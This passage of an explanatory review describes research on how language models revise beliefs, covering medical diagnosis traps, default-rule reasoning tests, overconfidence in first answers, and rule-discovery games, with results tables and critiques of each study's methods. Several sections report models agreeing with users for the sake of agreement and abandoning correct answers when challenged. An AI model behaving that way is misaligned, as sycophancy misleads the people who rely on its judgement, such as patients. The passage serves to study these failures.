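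Most models still score poorly on mARC. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 61 models on a collection of medical tests, and their average score on mARC was 37%, though many of the models were small.

### When one detail changes the diagnosis

mARC has no version of each question without the trap, so a wrong answer could also come from missing knowledge. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, dealt with this by building 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The two cases in a pair are almost identical, but a small change in the decisive evidence makes a different diagnosis correct.

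In one pair, a 22-year-old smoker has sudden stabbing chest pain, breathlessness, a fast pulse and low blood oxygen, and someone in his family has had a collapsed lung. In the control case, he has previously had a collapsed lung himself, and the correct diagnosis is another one. In the trap case, he has previously had a blood clot in a deep vein, and the correct diagnosis is a pulmonary embolism, a clot that has travelled to the lungs. The model in this example diagnosed a collapsed lung both times.

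Chen and colleagues selected cases from DDXPlus, a dataset for automatic diagnosis, in which the correct diagnosis and its strongest rival differed in probability by less than half a percentage point. They then used an LLM to create a trap version of each case by replacing the evidence for the correct diagnosis with evidence for the rival. They kept a pair of original and trap cases only if at least two of three models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) judged that the trap case pointed to the rival diagnosis. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs and found 96.1% of them valid.

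The main measure is the bias trap rate:

The measure is the fraction of pairs in which the model repeats its control diagnosis for the trap, counting only pairs in which it gets the control right.

GPT-5, for example, got the control right in 543 of every 1,000 pairs. On the traps in those 543 pairs, it repeated the old diagnosis in 282 (a trap rate of 52%), gave the correct diagnosis in 158, and gave some third diagnosis in 103. The last column of the table, calculated from the published rates, shows how often a model that got the control right also got the trap right.

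| System | Control right | Both right | Bias trap rate | Trap right, if control right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% | 29% |
| Kimi-K2 | 47.8% | 12.5% | 47.1% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2% | 11.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 11.9% | 43.5% | 29% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45.0% | 7.2% | 66.1% | 16% |
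| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 14.9% | 3.2% | 36.7% | 21% |
| MDAgents with Qwen3-32B | 29.7% | 10.3% | 40.3% | 35% |
| ECR-Agent with Qwen3-32B | 69.5% | 24.2% | 33.8% | 35% |

Chen and colleagues' results only weakly support their conclusion that stronger models have stronger priors and are therefore easier to trap. GPT-5 had a high trap rate, but it got both cases right more often than any other model working on its own. Lingshu-7B had the lowest trap rate of the single models, but it rarely diagnosed the trap case correctly and often gave a third, wrong diagnosis. A low trap rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a model weighs evidence well.

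GPT-5 also classified the models' explanations for their wrong answers, and human experts checked a subset. In just over a third of GPT-5's own errors, the explanation never mentioned the changed evidence. A model may use evidence without mentioning it, so it is uncertain how often GPT-5 ignored the change. Other explanations mentioned the changed evidence but did not analyse it enough, or gave an invented reason why it fitted the old diagnosis.

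### ECR-Agent

Chen and colleagues propose a remedy, ECR-Agent, which leads an LLM (here Qwen3-32B) through a fixed procedure. The LLM first lists five candidate diagnoses. Separately, it summarises the facts of the case with no diagnosis in mind and marks each as present, absent or not mentioned. The program links the facts to the candidates in a graph and searches medical databases for features that would tell the candidates apart. It then works backwards from each candidate to the findings a doctor should see if that diagnosis were true. Each candidate receives a score:

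*S* = *w*₁ × (matching findings) − *w*₂ × (conflicting findings) − *w*₃ × (expected findings that are missing),

where the weights *w* set how much each kind of finding counts. The LLM makes its final choice from its first impression, the graph with its scores, and similar cases it has already solved. Those come from a training phase with 853 cases, in which GPT-5 gave feedback on wrong diagnoses.

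The share of pairs in which Qwen3-32B got both cases right doubled, from 11.9% to 24.2%. Most of the gain came from better diagnosis in general. Accuracy on the control cases rose from 40% to 69%, but in pairs where the model got the control right, its accuracy on the trap rose only from 29% to 35%. MDAgents, an earlier system in which several LLM agents debate a case, also reached 35% on that measure, although it got far fewer controls right. ECR-Agent was also trained on cases from the same source. Without that training, it got 55% of the controls right, and 36% of the traps in those pairs. The procedure itself therefore seems to reduce fixation somewhat, and the training seems mainly to improve diagnosis.

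The published record of the chest-pain case shows some weaknesses in the scoring. ECR-Agent reached the right diagnosis, but it wrongly treated the earlier clot as ruling out a collapsed lung. It also counted sudden breathlessness twice in favour of an embolism. Finally, it counted the lack of a scan showing a collapsed lung against that diagnosis, which would be valid only if someone had looked for one, and the case mentions no scan.

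### Why mARC and MedEinst point in different directions

The mARC follow-up suggests that strong reasoning models have largely overcome this kind of fixation, while MedEinst suggests that they are still very prone to it. Differences in the models tested cannot fully explain this disagreement, because Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the physicians on mARC but fell for 61% of the traps in MedEinst.

The tasks differ in how conclusive the evidence is and in whether the model is given possible answers. In one, the patient has no brain and so cannot have a brain bleed, and the right answer is one of five listed options. In MedEinst, the model has to name the diagnosis itself, and the changed fact is one ordinary line in a long list of symptoms. That fact changes only the probabilities. A past clot makes an embolism more likely, but a young man who smokes and has a family history of collapsed lungs may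 still have a collapsed lung.

Chen and colleagues chose cases where diagnoses were nearly tied, so that a small change would alter which was most likely, but these ties depend on the probabilities in DDXPlus. A model with somewhat different but reasonable probabilities could keep the old diagnosis without ignoring any evidence. Even GPT-5 got only 54% of the control cases right, which suggests that the diagnosis a model rates most likely often differs from the dataset's. Some of the errors that MedEinst attributes to fixation are probably due to such differences.

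The reasoning settings also differed. Shidara and colleagues chose the highest available effort, whereas Chen and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning and did not report an effort setting. Warner and colleagues found that larger reasoning budgets almost always raised scores on their medical tests, so more effort might also have helped on MedEinst. No physicians took MedEinst, so it is unclear whether a trap rate of 50% is worse than a doctor's.

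The two tests suggest that the best reasoning models usually notice a fact that rules out the familiar explanation, but are less reliable when a fact only makes another explanation more likely. Running the same models on both tests at several reasoning settings would show how much of the difference is due to reasoning effort.

### Premature closure

A doctor or a model can also settle on a plausible diagnosis before considering all the evidence, an error known as premature closure. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* (Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient with fatigue and anaemia who has also had weight loss and changed bowel habits for five months. A model that diagnoses only iron deficiency misses the possibility of bowel cancer.

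LLMs now make few errors on ordinary exam questions. Diyasena and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 193 questions from a British exam for hospital doctors, three times each, and it answered 94.8% correctly in its fast mode and 97.2% in its reasoning mode. But the familiar pattern usually leads to the right answer on such an exam, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can abandon the pattern when it leads to a wrong one.

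*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 cases that presented information in stages. For each case, a model first had to select all the diagnoses that fitted the early information (the differential diagnosis), then answer questions about tests, the final diagnosis and treatment. The hospital group Mass General Brigham reported in its announcement of the study, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, that every model gave the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed on the differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time.

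The 80% figure overstates the weakness because an answer counts as a failure unless it includes every correct option and no incorrect one. If a question has eight options and a model judges each correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole question right only 17% of the time. The accuracy scores, which appear to give partial credit, show a much smaller gap. Claude 4.5 Opus scored only 5 percentage points lower on differential diagnoses than on choosing tests.

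Rao and colleagues interpret the failures as premature closure, meaning that the models settled too early on a single answer. The failure rate can't show this, because listing too many diagnoses also counts as a failure. The high accuracy on final diagnoses also suggests that an incomplete first list did not usually keep the models from reaching the right diagnosis, even though their earlier answers stayed in the conversation. Tests of belief revision, which track how a model's answer changes as each piece of evidence arrives, examine premature closure more directly.

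Rao and colleagues also left reasoning off wherever it was optional and turned off web search, so the results don't show the full ability of models such as Claude 4.5 Opus. The researchers acknowledge that the cases are public and may have been in the training data, which would have raised the models' scores.

To summarise performance, Rao and colleagues devised the PrIME-LLM score. They plot a model's accuracy on the five kinds of question (the four above and a miscellaneous group) along five evenly spaced axes, connect the points, and divide the enclosed area by that of a perfect model. With accuracies *a*₁ to *a*₅, this equals

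(*a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₂*a*₃ + *a*₃*a*₄ + *a*₄*a*₅ + *a*₅*a*₁) / 5.

The scores ranged from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4, and models built for reasoning averaged 0.76, compared with 0.67 for the others. Rao and colleagues value the score because it rewards balance and separates models more clearly than overall accuracy, which ranged only from 0.81 to 0.90. But much of the extra separation comes from multiplying accuracies together, since a model with 0.9 on everything scores 0.81 and one with 0.8 scores 0.64. The score also rewards balance only slightly. A model with four accuracies of 0.9 and one of 0.5 averages 0.82 and scores 0.67, the same as a model with 0.82 on everything.

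### When the patient supplies the explanation

Sometimes the mistaken explanation comes from the user. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) uses GPT-4o-mini to play patients in 1,273 cases from US medical exam questions. In the biased version, the patient believes a wrong answer, emphasises the symptoms that fit it, and mentions the others but plays them down. The model being tested talks with the patient for three rounds and then chooses one of four answers.

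All six models lost accuracy. In a second arrangement, the same models held the conversation, but o1-mini, an early reasoning model, read the transcript and chose the answer. The last column shows how much accuracy fell from ordinary to biased patients in this arrangement.

| Model | Ordinary patient | Biased patient | Loss (points) | Loss if o1-mini chooses (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 8.5 | 12.4 |
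| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 22.0 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 19.5 | 11.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 39.0 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 25.8 | 12.5 |

Between 47% and 81% of the errors with biased patients matched the patient's belief. Zuo and colleagues compare this with the 33% expected if errors were spread randomly across the three wrong answers. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the patient's belief, because they deliberately gave the patient the most misleading wrong answer, which would attract more than a third of the errors anyway. The fall in accuracy is stronger evidence, since the medical facts were the same in both versions.

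The simulated patients were more stubborn than many real ones, and all six models date from 2024 or earlier. The patient's belief was also wrong in every biased consultation. A real patient's suspicion is sometimes right, so a model that ignored it would do well in this simulation but could miss useful evidence in practice.

Instructions helped only a little. Telling the models to consider all relevant medical aspects improved every model by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points. Telling them to watch for the patient's bias helped four models and harmed two. Telling them to separate objective facts from the patient's opinions before deciding helped two and harmed four.

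Reasoning made a much larger difference. When o1-mini held the whole conversation, its accuracy fell only from 87.2% to 85.1% with biased patients. When another model held the conversation and o1-mini made the decision, accuracy with biased patients rose for every model except GPT-4o. Zuo and colleagues calculate that this recovered about 90% to 140% of the lost accuracy for the other five, but part of that gain comes from o1-mini's greater skill with any patient, biased or not. The losses of 5.5 to 14.8 points in the last column better show how much the patient's belief still matters. They exceed the 2.1 points o1-mini lost on its own, probably because the first model had let the patient's mistaken explanation shape the conversation that o1-mini read.

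## Revising a belief when evidence contradicts it

Tests of belief revision present the evidence one piece at a time and ask the model for an answer after each piece.

Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, built such a test from default rules such as "birds fly", to which penguins are an exception. Because a model could answer questions about penguins from memory, the test gives its objects invented names such as "Kitylu". A simplified conversation might run like this:

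| New information | Does the information support the claim that the Kitylu floats? | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The Kitylu is red. Red objects are generally cubic, and cubic objects generally float. | Yes | (starting point) |
| The Kitylu is cubic. | Yes | Strengthens |
| The Kitylu is an exception to the rule about cubic objects. | No | Weakens |
| The Kitylu is also used in kitchens. | No | None |

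A program computes the correct answer after every turn. It stores the facts as a network of supporting and blocking links and follows the links from the object to the property in question. A fact about the object overrides any general rule, and a rule about a narrower class overrides one about a broader class. If two rules conflict and neither covers a narrower class, the correct answer is "unknown".

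Other conversations use a hierarchy of categories, in which a property passes from a category to everything below it unless some fact blocks it. The set has 900 conversations and 18,390 questions. In the default-rule conversations, the model also had to say after each fact whether it strengthened, weakened or did not affect support for the claim. The instructions allowed only one-word answers, although GPT-5-mini and one version of Qwen3-32B could reason before answering.

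### The bias gap

Sadhu and colleagues look at turns where the model's previous answer was "yes", and compare its accuracy after a supporting fact with its accuracy after a weakening one:

bias gap = accuracy after supporting facts − accuracy after weakening facts.

They also calculate an odds ratio from the numbers of right and wrong answers:

odds ratio = (right after supporting × wrong after weakening) / (wrong after supporting × right after weakening).

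Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 turns with a supporting fact and on 60 of 100 turns with a weakening fact. The bias gap is 0.30, and the odds ratio is (90 × 40) / (10 × 60), or 6. A model that handled both kinds of fact equally well would have a gap of 0 and a ratio of 1.

The study covered nine models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. The table shows some of the results on default rules. Its last column shows how often a model ended with its first answer even though the correct answer had changed.

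| Model | Right after supporting facts | Right after weakening facts | Bias gap | Kept first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (without reasoning) | 97.0% | 3.5% | 0.94 | 43% |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 0.67 | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 30.7% | 0.67 | 48% |
| Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.01 | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.7% | 14.9% | 0.55 | 19% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 0.09 | 5% |

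The odds ratio can mislead when a model makes almost no errors on supporting facts. Gemma-4-31B has a higher ratio than Llama-3.1-70B (18 vs. 13), even though its gap is far smaller.

Sadhu and colleagues call the bias near-universal because 17 of the 19 combinations of model and task type that they could test showed a statistically significant gap. But some of these gaps are tiny, such as the gap of less than 1 percentage point for Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning on default rules. The count also leaves out GPT-5-mini on the category hierarchies, where the odds ratio is undefined because the model made no errors on supporting facts. It answered correctly after 99.7% of the weakening facts there.

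Extended reasoning almost eliminated the gap in Qwen3-32B but lowered its accuracy on supporting facts somewhat. It does not reliably remove the gap, since GPT-5-mini also reasons before it answers and still had a gap of 0.67 on default rules.

### Confirmation bias or inertia?

To be correct, a model that has just answered "yes" only needs to repeat that answer after a supporting fact, but has to change it after a weakening one. A program that always answered "yes", or that ignored every new fact and repeated its last answer, would therefore have a bias gap of about 1 without favouring any evidence.

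Turns where the model had previously answered "unknown" could help separate these explanations, because supporting and weakening facts should both change that answer. Inertia would cause errors after both kinds of fact, whereas a preference for evidence that fits the current belief would cause no particular difficulty. Sadhu and colleagues defined this condition but did not report the models' accuracy in it. They also excluded turns where a model that had answered "no" received a supporting fact, which would have exposed any habit of saying "yes".

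Responses to irrelevant facts give some indirect evidence about whether the models are inert. When the new fact concerned a different branch of the hierarchy, GPT-5.1 wrongly changed its answer on only about 1% of turns, and an inert model would also rarely change its answer. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly changed its answer on about a third of these turns, so inertia alone is unlikely to explain its gap of 0.48 on the hierarchies.

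GPT-5-mini was wrong after 80% of the weakening facts, but it almost never kept its first answer to the end when the correct answer had changed. It may have revised its answer a few turns late, or it may have often answered "unknown" where the program required "no". The second would be a much milder error, because learning that the Kitylu is not cubic removes the reason to think it floats without giving any reason to think it sinks.

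GPT-5-mini also labelled 95.4% of the weakening facts as weakening, despite answering only 20.3% of those turns correctly. Sadhu and colleagues describe this as knowing the effect of a fact without acting on it. Two results show that this description does not fit every model. First, some models also applied the weakening label to negative-sounding facts that had no effect because an earlier fact had already defeated the claim. Second, the researchers asked six models for the label before the answer instead of after it.

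| Model | Weakening facts labelled "weakening" | Facts with no effect labelled "weakening" | Weakening facts labelled "weakening", questions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.4% | 7.1% | not tested |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.0% | 20.4% | 26.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.1% | 83.9% | not tested |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.3% | 78.6% | 41.4% |

Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B used the label almost as often when the fact changed nothing as when it changed something, so they were probably reacting to negative wording. GPT-5-mini distinguished the two cases. When the label came before the answer, correct labels became much rarer in most of the six models, which suggests that these models had been deriving the label from their answer. It is unknown whether this is also true of GPT-5-mini.

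Reversing the order of the questions left the bias gap about the same or larger in all six models, so the order does not cause the gap. But inertia would still produce the gap after the reversal, just as confirmation bias would. DERELAB is good evidence that models often fail to withdraw a conclusion, especially when they answer without reasoning, but weak evidence that they give supporting facts too much weight.

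### Persistence in a first answer

A tester can hide a model's earlier answer from it, which is impossible with a person who remembers answering. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used this to isolate the effect of having already answered in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked LLMs which of two latitudes was correct for a given city. They then passed on advice supposedly from another LLM, stated that LLM's accuracy, and asked for a final answer. The model could see its first answer in half of the trials, and in the other half the researchers replaced it with "xx".

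Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. When the first answer was visible and the model received no advice, it never changed its answer, and its confidence was on average 21 percentage points higher than it should have been, even though it had no new information to justify an increase.

Simple copying does not explain this. In a separate experiment with very easy questions (which of two numbers is even?), the researchers replaced the model's answer with the wrong one, and the model corrected it about three quarters of the time. The effect depended on the answer's attributed source. When the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different LLM, Gemma changed it about as often as it changed a hidden one. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar effect in six openly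 published models, which were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user.

The models in DERELAB answered in one continuous conversation, so this effect may account for part of the bias gap. Repeating the test with the earlier answers hidden would show how much.

### Entrenchment during reasoning

A model's view can also become more firmly held as it reasons, without any outside evidence. To detect this, *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses a property of Bayesian updating. A rational reasoner's expected change in an estimate is always zero, because someone who expects the next piece of evidence to raise the estimate, on balance, should raise it now.

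In the treatment example, for instance, the first finding appears in 150 of the 1,000 patients and raises their probability of illness from 10% to 40%. It is absent in the other 850, of whom 40 are ill, so their probability falls to 4.7%. The fall is smaller than the rise but more likely, and the two balance exactly because 15% of 40% plus 85% of 4.7% is 10%.

Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale. He and colleagues test for it by fitting a straight line to many updates,

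update = *β*₀ + *M* × prior + error,

where the update is the later probability minus the prior. The slope *M* is the Martingale Score, and for a rational reasoner it should be zero apart from chance. Suppose a model initially puts three events at 20%, 50% and 80%, and after reasoning puts them at 14%, 50% and 86%. The updates are −6, 0 and +6 points. They rise by 12 points as the prior rises by 60, so *M* is 0.2. A positive score like this means that high estimates tend to go up and low ones down, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A negative score would mean that the model tends to retreat from its first view.

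They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 4 models on three kinds of question:

- forecasts of real events, taken from the websites Metaculus and Polymarket
- contested opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against them
- whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews

The models reasoned step by step or debated with a copy of themselves, under three prompts. GPT-4o then read the reasoning and assigned a probability after each step.

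With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. The scores averaged 0.04 for forecasts and 0.10 for contested opinions. A score of 0.10 means that if one opinion starts 60 points higher than another, its update is on average 6 points higher at each step, and this can add up over a long chain of reasoning. The published average for paper reviews is 0.086, but it was calculated with negative scores counted as positive. With the signs restored, the average is 0.057.

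All three negative scores came from paper reviews under a prompt that told the model to argue only for its existing belief. This prompt should have the opposite effect. One possible reason is that the first estimates were already close to 0% or 100% and could hardly become more extreme.

DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model tested, was the least entrenched. A prompt that asked for critical thinking made almost no difference on average. Debate brought forecast scores close to zero, but paper review scores averaged 0.14 with debate, higher than with step-by-step reasoning. Each step in a debate is a whole speech, so the debate and step-by-step averages are not strictly comparable.

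A positive score shows that the early and late estimates are inconsistent, but not which of them is wrong. A model that started too cautious and correctly became more confident would also score above zero. He and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation, because the set-ups with larger scores tended to make less accurate forecasts. They could not show the same for paper reviews.

The measured "beliefs" also partly reflect GPT-4o's own judgment, since its instructions asked for its own assessment as an independent observer. Two people who rated a small sample mostly agreed with it (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72). But the score measures how the written reasoning changes a reader's belief, which may differ from how it changes the model's. The models received no outside evidence while reasoning, so the results don't show how they would respond to a fact that contradicted their beliefs.

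### Giving way too easily

Users also complain that models do the opposite and abandon a correct answer as soon as someone objects. Kumaran and colleagues found this in the same experiment. Suppose a model is 75% sure of option A, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses B. The advice has a likelihood ratio of 0.30/0.70 for A, which lowers the odds of A from 3 to 1.29 and its probability from 75% to 56%. A is still more likely, so the model should become less confident but keep its answer.

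When Gemma 3 12B could not see its first answer, opposing advice reduced its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have. At that rate, the 75% in the example would fall to about 27%, and the model would switch to B. Supporting advice changed its confidence only 1.1 times as much as it should have. Kumaran and colleagues therefore conclude that the model showed no confirmation bias under these conditions.

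A general tendency to trust advice too much cannot fully explain the difference. In the example, a model that counted all advice twice would lower its confidence 2.1 times as far as it should after opposing advice, but would also raise it 1.5 times as far as it should after supporting advice.

An adviser who is right 50% of the time on a question with two options provides no information. Gemma still usually switched its answer when such an adviser disagreed, unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. For an adviser with 70% accuracy, this confidence threshold was 96%, when it should have been 70%. Some of the switching was random, since the model sometimes changed a hidden answer without any advice.

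The two errors partly cancelled out when the first answer was visible. Opposing advice changed the answer in 39% of those trials, compared with 85% of trials in which the first answer was hidden. The model's final confidence in its first answer was 9 points too high when the answer was visible and 30 points too low when it was hidden.

Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o also made both errors. OpenAI's o1-preview stuck to visible answers too, but the researchers could not measure its over-reaction because it does not provide the probabilities behind its answers. Kumaran and colleagues have since published the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not apply to current reasoning models.

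### Justified updating and mere agreement

A model can reasonably move towards a user's view, such as a patient's suspicion about a diagnosis. Moving further than is reasonable is sycophancy, or agreement for the sake of agreeing. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) separate the two by asking a model for the same probability when the prompt contains no opinion, the opinion of a named third person, or the same opinion introduced with "I believe".

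The third person's opinion serves as a control for the information that an opinion carries. Any further shift is a response to the fact that the user holds it:

user effect = ln(odds given the user's opinion) − ln(odds given the third person's opinion).

If a model assigns a 60% probability to an outcome when a third person expects it and 70% when the user does, the odds rise from 1.5 to 2.33, and the user effect is 0.44.

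The questions were about how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether a behaviour was acceptable in a particular country. Every model shifted further for the user than for the third person, but the size of this difference varied widely between models. The last column shows how the effect would change an estimate of 50%.

| Model | User effect | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|
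| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.07 | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.08 | 52% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.20 | 55% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.35 | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.62 | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.16 | 76% |

The control makes a large difference for GPT-4o-mini. The model shifted by 0.40 when it was given the user's opinion rather than no opinion, but it shifted by 0.32 when the opinion was attributed to a third person. Without the control, it would have looked five times as sycophantic. The control is imperfect because users often know more about their own affairs than a stranger does and may deserve extra weight, but these questions were not about the user, so this matters little.

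Atwell and colleagues also test whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another. They ask the model for its prior, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, and the probability of the evidence if the claim is false. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the posterior and compare it with the one the model states. Even with no user opinion in the prompt, the typical error was about 20 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, 27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 45 for Mistral 7B. Adding the user's opinion changed the overall error by only about one point for GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

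This small average combines two opposite effects. The user's agreement increased the error when a model had already raised its estimate too far, and reduced it when the model had not raised its estimate far enough. The first result is true by definition, because the analysis included only cases where the user's opinion pushed the estimate further up. The second result matters because a sycophantic model can end up closer to the right probability by accident, so better accuracy after a user speaks does not prove that the model weighed the user's opinion sensibly.

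Training for consistency with Bayes' rule reduced favouritism towards the user, but did not necessarily stop models from relying too heavily on opinions. After Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent answers, the model largely stopped treating the user as special, and the user effect fell from 1.16 to 0.12. But it also started to follow other people, and its shift towards a third person's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66.

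### When models under-react and when they over-react

The results suggest that models under-react when they can see their earlier answer and must work out that a new fact undermines it. They over-react when someone states the opposite conclusion, especially when they cannot see their own answer. In DERELAB, the model must infer that the Kitylu does not float. In the latitude experiment, the adviser names the other option, so the model can adopt it without reasoning. This comparison is tentative because the studies also differ in their models and tasks.

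The length of an interaction can also affect how much a model updates its beliefs. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tracked how Llama 3.1 70B updated its beliefs about an opponent over repeated games. Its updates were about the right size in early rounds but became too small later. Long interactions do not always have this effect. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models choosing laboratory experiments over-reacted to new data and showed no entrenchment.

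A user who wants a model to reconsider an answer can guard against both errors by starting a new conversation and presenting the contrary evidence without saying which conclusion it supports. The model then sees neither its earlier answer nor the user's opinion, either of which could sway it.

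## Choosing which evidence to gather

In the tests of belief revision, the researchers chose which evidence each model saw. Agents often have to make that choice themselves, such as which experiment to run, which database to search or what to ask the user. If an agent picks tests that would give the same result whether or not its belief is true, it can interpret every result correctly and still never discover that the belief is false.

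### The 2-4-6 game

Peter Wason, who also devised the card puzzle with the ace and the seven, demonstrated this in 1960 with a guessing game. The player hears that 2-4-6 fits a hidden rule and tries to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers. The experimenter says only whether each set fits. Wason's rule was "any three numbers in increasing order", but people tend to start with a narrower guess, such as "even numbers that go up by two". A game might go as follows:

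| Current guess | Test | Does the test fit the guess? | Does it fit the rule? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers that go up by two | 8-10-12 | Yes | Yes | The guess stands |
| Even numbers that go up by two | 20-22-24 | Yes | Yes | The guess stands |
| Even numbers that go up by two | 3-5-7 | No | Yes | The guess is wrong |
| Numbers that go up by two | 1-2-9 | No | Yes | The guess is wrong |
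| Increasing numbers | 9-5-1 | No | No | The guess stands |

A player who kept testing sequences like those in the first two turns would hear "yes" every time and keep the wrong guess. The sequence 8-10-12 fits both "even numbers that go up by two" and "increasing numbers", so a "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't favor either rule. Testing 3-5-7 would distinguish between them because it fits only the second.

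Six of Wason's 29 participants named the right rule on their first attempt. These six had made an average of 1.79 tests that contradicted their current guess for every test that fitted it, while the others had made 0.24. Psychologists traditionally called the preference for tests that fit one's current guess confirmation bias.

In 1987 Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha objected that testing an example that fits a guess can also refute the guess. Suppose the rule is "even numbers that go up by two" and the player guesses "increasing numbers". The set 1-2-9 fits this guess, and the answer "no" refutes it. A set that does not fit the guess, such as 9-5-1, would be useless because the answer would be "no" under either rule. Testing only examples that fit works well when the guess is too broad, but it cannot refute a guess that is too narrow.

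An agent looking for the cause of failed payments faces the same problem. Suppose it suspects that payments from Germany fail, when in fact all payments in euros fail. Testing more German payments will never reveal the mistake, but testing a French one will. If instead only German payments above 1,000 euros fail, testing a small German payment will reveal the mistake. The agent does not know which mistake it has made, so it needs both kinds of test.

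### How LLMs play the game

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had LLMs play a version of the game with many different rules. They count 11 models because three of the eight played both with and without reasoning. Each of the 80 test games had 45 rounds. In each round, the model guessed the rule, proposed three numbers and learned whether they fitted the rule, but never whether its guess was right.

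The starting numbers always fitted four possible rules. For 97-67-37, the rules were that all the numbers are prime, that no number is larger than the one before it, that all are positive, and that at least one is prime. An obvious first guess, descending prime numbers, is narrower than each of the four rules, so only a test that does not fit the guess can show that it is wrong.

The researchers also tried two instructions from studies of people. The first, "Think in opposites," was to pick a feature of an example and test numbers with the opposite feature, such as odd numbers after even ones. For the second, they called sets that fit the rule DAX and sets that do not MED, and asked the model for a rule for each. An example that fits the model's MED rule falls outside its DAX rule, so even a player who looks only for fitting examples will test the DAX rule properly.

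The table shows how often some of the models found the rule. The numbers in brackets are the ratios of non-fitting to fitting tests.

| Model | No help | Think in opposites | Two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% (0.66) | 78% (0.75) | 78% (0.77) |
| QwQ-32B | 50% (0.36) | 59% (0.37) | 58% (0.81) |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 41% (0.14) | 61% (0.54) | 60% (0.77) |
| Qwen3-32B without reasoning | 33% (0.50) | 36% (0.63) | 10% (0.46) |
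| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 21% (0.15) | 36% (0.35) | 40% (0.55) |
| Qwen3-8B without reasoning | 6% (0.35) | 6% (0.30) | 8% (0.57) |
| GPT-4o | 11% (0.25) | 16% (0.17) | 14% (0.34) |

Without help, every configuration made more fitting tests than non-fitting ones. Reasoning raised the success of all three Qwen3 models but made non-fitting tests rarer. In Qwen3-32B, their share fell from a third of all tests to an eighth. Reasoning therefore probably helped the models make better guesses from the answers they got, rather than choose better tests. But some non-fitting tests are accidental. For example, a model that guesses "all prime" might propose 91 because it mistakes 91 for a prime. Such slips are probably more common without reasoning, so reasoning may have changed the models' strategy less than the drop in non-fitting tests suggests.

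The success measure is lenient because it counts a correct guess in any round, even if the model abandons that guess in the next. Without help, all of GPT-4o's successes were first guesses, made before it had tested anything.

Jhaveri and colleagues report that the instructions raised average success from 42% to 56% in the six configurations with reasoning. In the other five, thinking in opposites raised average success from 19% to 25%, while the two-rule instruction lowered it to 13%. The two-rule instruction raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success on rules about positive and negative numbers from 6 games out of 15 to 14, but lowered it on rules about odd and even numbers from 13 to 8.

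### Training models to look for counterexamples

The team then trained Qwen3 models to test in this way without the instruction. A teacher model played 1,600 training games with the instruction to think in opposites, and the researchers saved its reasoning and proposed numbers from every round, which gave 72,000 examples. They replaced the instruction with the ordinary prompt and trained a student model to reproduce the teacher's output. The test games used different rules from the training games.

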